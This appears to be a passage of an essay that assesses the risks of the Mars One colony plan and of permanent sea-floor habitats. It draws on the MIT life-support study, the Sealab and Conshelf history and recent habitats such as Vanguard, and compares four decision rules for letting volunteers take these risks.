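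In the first run a settler suffocated after about 68 days, although the plants were making too much oxygen. As the crops ripened, the extra oxygen raised the pressure, and valves let air out to lower it. The valves could not release oxygen alone, so nitrogen escaped with it. The system then added nitrogen from a tank to keep oxygen below 30 per cent of the air, the limit for fire safety. This cycle repeated until the tank ran dry on day 66. The base also leaked slowly and now had no nitrogen to make up the loss. The pressure fell until each breath contained too little oxygen, even though oxygen made up a larger share of the air than before.

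The simulation was a test of Mars One's design and not a forecast, although news stories reported that settlers would start dying after 68 days. It left out everything the base might extract from Martian soil and air. Including those resources wouldn't easily have saved the crew, because a machine able to collect enough nitrogen would have been prohibitively large, according to MIT News' *Mars One (and done?)*. Real settlers might also have noticed the nitrogen running low and switched off the lamps over some crops, but they would then have gone hungry, since feeding four people took about 200 square metres of crops and Mars One had planned for 50.

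The team found two solutions. Settlers could grow the crops in a separate chamber and remove the extra oxygen with a device that nobody had yet built for space. Or they could bring all their food from Earth, about 2,350 kg for four people over 26 months, which was cheaper.

Spare parts were harder to deal with. After 130 months they would make up 62 per cent of everything arriving from Earth. The team wanted a 99 per cent chance that the spares would last from one delivery to the next. Over thirty years, which contain about 14 such intervals, a settlement that met this standard every time would still have about a 13 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^14) of running short at least once. A shortage needn't be fatal, because the base had a second life support unit.

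Do, Owens and colleagues (2015) updated the analysis in *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission* and concluded that the plan was not feasible as publicly described. By the fifth crew, launching only part of the equipment and spares would cost about half of NASA's annual budget. The cost would keep rising because Mars One planned no return flights, which saved money but meant supplying a growing number of people for the rest of their lives.

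Lansdorp replied in Universe Today's *Mars One Dustup* that the MIT team had analysed a different mission, because the team had assumed space station technology. He said that hospitals and armies already used machines that remove oxygen, and that Mars One would test its life support on Mars for two years without a crew. If the test failed, "obviously we will not send humans". He also admitted in Popular Science's *MIT Students Claim Astronauts Will Starve On ‘Mars One’ Mission* that he hadn't read the whole study.

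The two-year test was his best point, but it could not have revealed that the crops would upset the balance of gases in the air. In the plan as Do and colleagues describe it, the first crew would start the food system after landing, so the test would have covered a base with no crops and nobody breathing in it.

The two sides debated in Washington in August 2015. The Space Review's *Red planet rumble* reports that Barry Finger, whose company was working on Mars One's life support, conceded most of the MIT team's points. Lansdorp said the public plan was not the one he would use. Someone would still have to develop the actual plan, at a cost of about $15 million, although he had said on television that a detailed plan existed.

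### Where Mars One fails

Mars One fails at the estimate of deaths because it had no actual plan whose risk anyone could calculate. *MIT Analysis Paints Bleak Outcome for Mars One Concept* (2014) notes that even the MIT study did not assess landing, power or communications. The six capsules would have been the main test of landing. Even if all six had landed safely, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a crash would have been 39 per cent.

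The historical record does not support a plan with near-certain early death. Informed volunteers have accepted risks of up to about one in six. If a crew of four shares one failing air supply, all four are likely to die.

The plan does better on whether machines could replace people and on the value of going. Its purpose was for people to live on Mars, which robots can't do for them. Three finalists spoke before the Washington debate, and The Space Review's reporter found them passionate but also realistic about the possibility that the mission might never happen.

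The volunteers could not give informed consent, because Mars One had no real plan for them to understand. Its screening was also limited, by Roche's account. He said the company knew him only from a video, an application form filled out mostly in one-word answers, and a ten-minute Skype interview. Writing in The Guardian (2015), he judged the selection far less rigorous than that of professional astronauts. He also described a published "top 10" of candidates ranked by supporter points, which people could earn by buying merchandise or donating. Mars One planned further screening at a simulated outpost and might have improved its checks, but that would not have made the volunteers' consent informed.

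In *Mars One: Human Subjects Concerns* (2017), the philosopher David Koepsell argued that the volunteers would be human subjects in an experiment. He thought international research rules, or at least a broader concern for ethical conduct, should protect them. He recommended a permanent ethics committee to oversee the project.

There is a good case for treating the first crew as research subjects, since they would be testing life support that had never kept anyone alive on Mars, and later crews would benefit from the results. But American research rules apply to systematic investigations meant to produce general knowledge, and moving to Mars to live there isn't obviously such an investigation. Test pilots also take unproven risks without an ethics board. I think Koepsell's argument holds for any medical data that a protective AI collects to help the next crew. The usual right to withdraw would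 be of little use, though, because a settler could refuse a blood test but not the air supply, which is the most dangerous thing being tested.

The plan would have harmed other people mainly through its finances. A Swiss court liquidated Mars One's commercial arm on 15 January 2019. By then the company had postponed its first landing from 2023 to 2032 at the earliest. Nobody died, because nobody had left Earth. If the company had collapsed after a landing, the settlers would have needed spare parts from a bankrupt firm, and governments would have had to choose between paying for the parts and letting the crew die. A protector should require the company to put the money for supplies in a trust before launch.

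A stopping rule would at least have protected the second crew, which wasn't due to leave until 2026, well after day 68. But the company's income depended on broadcasts, which would have given it a reason to keep launching.

These failures are not a case against settling Mars in general. The Space Review's *Failure to launch*, which opposes the venture, says any crewed Mars mission would face many of the same problems.

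### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the AI now repairs the plan in stages. It rewrites the briefing at each stage, the volunteers pass their interviews, and a trust holds the money. The table lists the numbers the AI would use.

| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 4 people every 26 months | Sourced: Mars One's plan |
| First death in the published design | About day 68 | Sourced: MIT simulation |
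| Early risk once robots have built and tested the base | 35% | Assumed |
| Early risk after more work on ships and base | 10% | Assumed |
| Yearly hazard after the first year | 2% | Assumed |
| Risk of the flight home | 10% | Assumed |

Early risk is the chance of dying on the way or in the first year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, so the last row adds a return ship to a venture that already has a tested base and a 10 per cent early risk.

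| Version | Free choice after disclosure | Ceiling of one in six | Ceiling with exceptions | Refusal until the danger falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Wait |
| Robots build and test the base | Go | Wait | Wait, unless the case is exceptional | Wait |
| Early risk falls to 10% | Go | Go | Go | Go only if the AI had named 10% or more |
| A return ship waits | Go | Go | Go | Same as above |

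Under the free-choice rule, volunteers may go only after the robots have fixed the air. Before then, an honest briefing would tell them that the design will probably suffocate them, and anyone who still wanted to board would fail the competence check. Once the air is fixed, volunteers face a large but survivable risk, and the rule lets them take it. The robots' test has to include crops and something that uses oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide as a crew would. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Humans Start Colonizing Mars in Ten Years?* reports that the MIT team itself urged testing all the habitat equipment on Mars before sending people.

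Under either ceiling, the case for permission depends on the risk falling from 35 to 10 per cent. A 10 per cent risk lies between the death rates of the Antarctic expeditions and the air mail pilots, so informed people have accepted similar risks. Few exceptions would be reasonable at 35 per cent, which is more than twice the ceiling.

A return ship doesn't prevent early deaths, but without one, a volunteer commits to every later year in a single decision. With a 10 per cent risk of death in the first year and 2 per cent in each year after that, the total risk passes one in six before the end of the fifth year. If the one-in-six ceiling covers all the risk a person accepts in a single decision, it forbids the one-way trip.

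With a return ship on the pad, settlers can decide at each launch window whether to stay or go home. Going out carries a 10 per cent risk, staying another 26 months about 4 per cent, and flying home 10 per cent. Each decision is under the ceiling, so the return ship now changes the verdict. The settlers make a new choice each time, knowing how the base has performed so far, which answers the objection that this only divides one large risk into acceptable parts.

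The ship is also worth a lot to a settler who uses it. A 36-year-old who has survived the first year and would otherwise live to 85 can expect about 31 more years by staying and 44 by flying home, ignoring travel time. Older settlers gain less. Anyone who would otherwise have fewer than about 11 years left can expect to live longer by staying on Mars, because the risk of the flight outweighs the risk they would avoid by leaving.

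### How people live under pressure

Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere, the normal air pressure at sea level, for every 10 metres of depth. Most sea-floor habitats keep the air inside at the same pressure as the water outside, so the crew can swim in and out through an open hatch in the floor. At that pressure, the crew's blood and tissues absorb extra gas. If crew members come up too fast, the gas forms bubbles, as in an opened bottle of fizzy water, and causes decompression sickness, which can cripple or kill.

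A diver normally has to come up more slowly the longer the dive lasts. After about a day at one depth, though, the body has absorbed nearly all the gas it can hold at that pressure. This is called saturation, and from then on decompression takes as long after a month as after a day. From 1957, George Bond, a US Navy doctor, led the experiments that established this. Decompression takes most of a day from about 17 metres and four or five days from 100 metres. At greater depths divers breathe mostly helium, because nitrogen under high pressure is intoxicating.

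The alternative is a sealed hull kept at surface pressure, like a submarine's. The crew needs no decompression, but the hull has to withstand the full pressure of the water outside.

### From Conshelf to Vanguard

In 1962, the French explorer Jacques Cousteau put two men in a steel cylinder, Conshelf I, 10 metres down off Marseille for a week. The next year five men spent a month at about the same depth in the Red Sea, while two others spent a week in a deeper cabin. For Conshelf III, in 1965, six men lived for three weeks at 100 metres and practised repairing an oil well. Cousteau had talked of people colonising the sea, but he built no more habitats.

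The US Navy ran its Sealab programme at the same time. Four men lived at 59 metres off Bermuda for 11 days in 1964, until an approaching storm ended the stay. A year later, three teams took turns in Sealab II at 62 metres off California, and the former astronaut Scott Carpenter stayed for 30 days.

The Sealab III habitat went down to about 185 metres in February 1969 and began leaking helium before anyone had moved in. Four divers tried to get inside to stop the leak, failed, and went back a few hours later. The aquanaut Berry Cannon convulsed and died during the second attempt, on 17 February. Investigators found that one of the team's breathing sets lacked the chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide, and concluded that carbon dioxide poisoning had probably killed him.

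Moran (2026), in *The US Navy once sent aquanauts to live on the ocean floor*, links the programme's collapse to Cannon's death. Cost was another argument against living on the sea floor. Oil companies found that divers could live under pressure in a chamber on a ship and ride a diving bell down to work, so they needed no house on the sea floor. A good stopping rule would have halted Sealab until engineers found the cause, then required them to determine whether the fault lay in one breathing set or in living at that depth. Cannon's death was mainly evidence of a fault in the breathing set.

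No one lives permanently on the sea floor, but there has been a small revival of undersea habitats. The German engineer Rüdiger Koch spent 120 days in a capsule 11 metres down off Panama, ending in January 2025. He kept the capsule at surface pressure and could climb a staircase to the house above. China plans a research station 2,000 metres down in the South China Sea, where six scientists could stay for up to a month from about 2030. At that depth a hull failure would probably kill everyone at once, as it did on *Titan*.

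The Aquarius habitat in Florida has housed scientists on the sea floor since 1993, according to PADI, a dive-training company. The engineering firm DEEP owns a newer habitat, Vanguard, which is part of a $100 million investment described in Offshore Engineer's *DEEP Expands U.S. Operations with $100m Investment*. Harris (2026), in *Take a look at this new private undersea habitat*, calls it the second in the Florida Keys. Vanguard is 17 metres deep and has a living space of 10.7 by 2.5 metres for up to four people on missions of five days or more, according to DEEP's *Vanguard installed at Tennessee Reef* (2026). In June the company was still testing it and had not yet trained its support crew. DEEP also plans a larger habitat, Sentinel.

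### Taking the sea-floor settlers through the same steps

Suppose a hundred people want to live permanently at 100 metres, the depth of Conshelf III, in ten separate habitats. The AI has even less evidence than it has for Mars, since nobody has ever spent years at that depth.

| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 100 metres | Sourced: Conshelf III |
| Longest Conshelf stay at that depth | 3 weeks | Sourced: Conshelf III |
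| Time to reach the surface safely | 4 to 5 days | Rule of thumb from saturation diving |
| Risk of the journey | Close to zero | Assumed |
| Yearly hazard | 1% | Assumed |

At 1 per cent a year, the AI should expect one death in the first year. A 35-year-old who stays for life loses almost 11 years of life on average, compared with 21 on the repaired Mars mission without a return ship. Someone who leaves after five years loses only about 2.3 years, because the danger ends when they go home.

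The estimate could be badly wrong, so the AI should check how large an error would change its verdict. If the true hazard in the habitat were five times higher, about five people would die in the first year, still far fewer than one in six. On Mars, the same error would raise a 10 per cent early risk to 41 per cent, and the AI would have to forbid the trip under either ceiling.

Machines are a better alternative to people in the sea than on Mars. They can inspect and repair a habitat from outside, which is the kind of work that killed Cannon. PADI says that underwater vehicles usually make little practical or economic sense for exploring the shallower sea floor. It has an interest in saying so because it trains divers, but delicate work such as planting coral may well need human hands. DEEP wants Vanguard for coral restoration, repeated sampling and studies of the crew's bodies. These are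 reasons for people to visit for a week or two, but they don't require anyone to live there permanently.

That leaves the wish to live in the sea for its own sake. DEEP states its mission as "to make humans aquatic", and some people will want that as sincerely as others want to live on Mars. Since the danger is much smaller, the AI can let people go for reasons that would seem too weak if the risk of early death were 35 per cent.

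Consent is easier to test in the deep-sea case, because volunteers can spend a month in a habitat, come up, and decide whether they liked it. They should decide on the surface, because living under pressure can significantly affect how well people think, as Musilova (2026) reports in *An aquanaut comes home*, an account of five days underwater with a crew. The AI could grant permission for a year at a time and ask residents to renew it after a visit to dry land.

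The comparison with Mars is least obvious for rescue. The surface is only 100 metres away, but a resident with a burst appendix can't swim up to a hospital without risking death from decompression. An astronaut in Earth orbit could get home sooner. Either a surgeon would have to come down, or a pressurised capsule would have to lift the patient and stay at pressure during treatment. DEEP (2026) runs Vanguard from a shore base that also handles emergencies, and a deeper settlement would need both a shore base and the capsule.

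The deep-sea settlers may put rescuers in more danger than the Mars settlers do, because rescuers can reach them. If an air plant fails, no volunteer can get to Mars in time to help, but divers on the habitat's support ship will be tempted to risk their lives. The AI should station robots and a rescue capsule near the habitat before anyone moves in, and forbid hurried second attempts like the one that killed Cannon.

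On these numbers, free choice and both ceilings would allow the sea-floor settlement. A policy of refusing until the danger falls would allow it only if the AI had set the acceptable level of danger at 1 per cent a year or higher.

The final table compares the two cases. Better evidence can settle the entries that depend on facts, but well-informed people may still disagree about the others.

| Step | Mars One | Permanent life at 100 metres | What the verdict depends on |
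|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating deaths | No usable forecast; the published design fails | About 1% a year, assumed | Facts |
| Comparing with history | Far above what informed volunteers have accepted | Low, but no long stays to compare | Facts |
| Checking machines | They can build the base but not live in it | They and short-stay crews can do the work | Facts about the work; values about living there |
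| Weighing the value of going | High for those who want a life on Mars | High for those who want a life in the sea | Values |
| Testing consent | Unsound, with no real plan to understand | Sound if volunteers try it and decide on land | Facts about understanding; values about permanent choices |
| Counting harm to others | Supplies for life, with no secure funding | Danger to rescue divers | Facts about the harm; values about how much others must bear |
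| Choosing a rule | All four stop it as advertised; three allow it at 10% early risk | Three allow it; the fourth needs a stated level | Values |
| Setting conditions | A base tested with crops, money in trust, a return ship | Yearly renewal, a rescue capsule, robots for outside repairs | Facts about what works; values about how much to demand |
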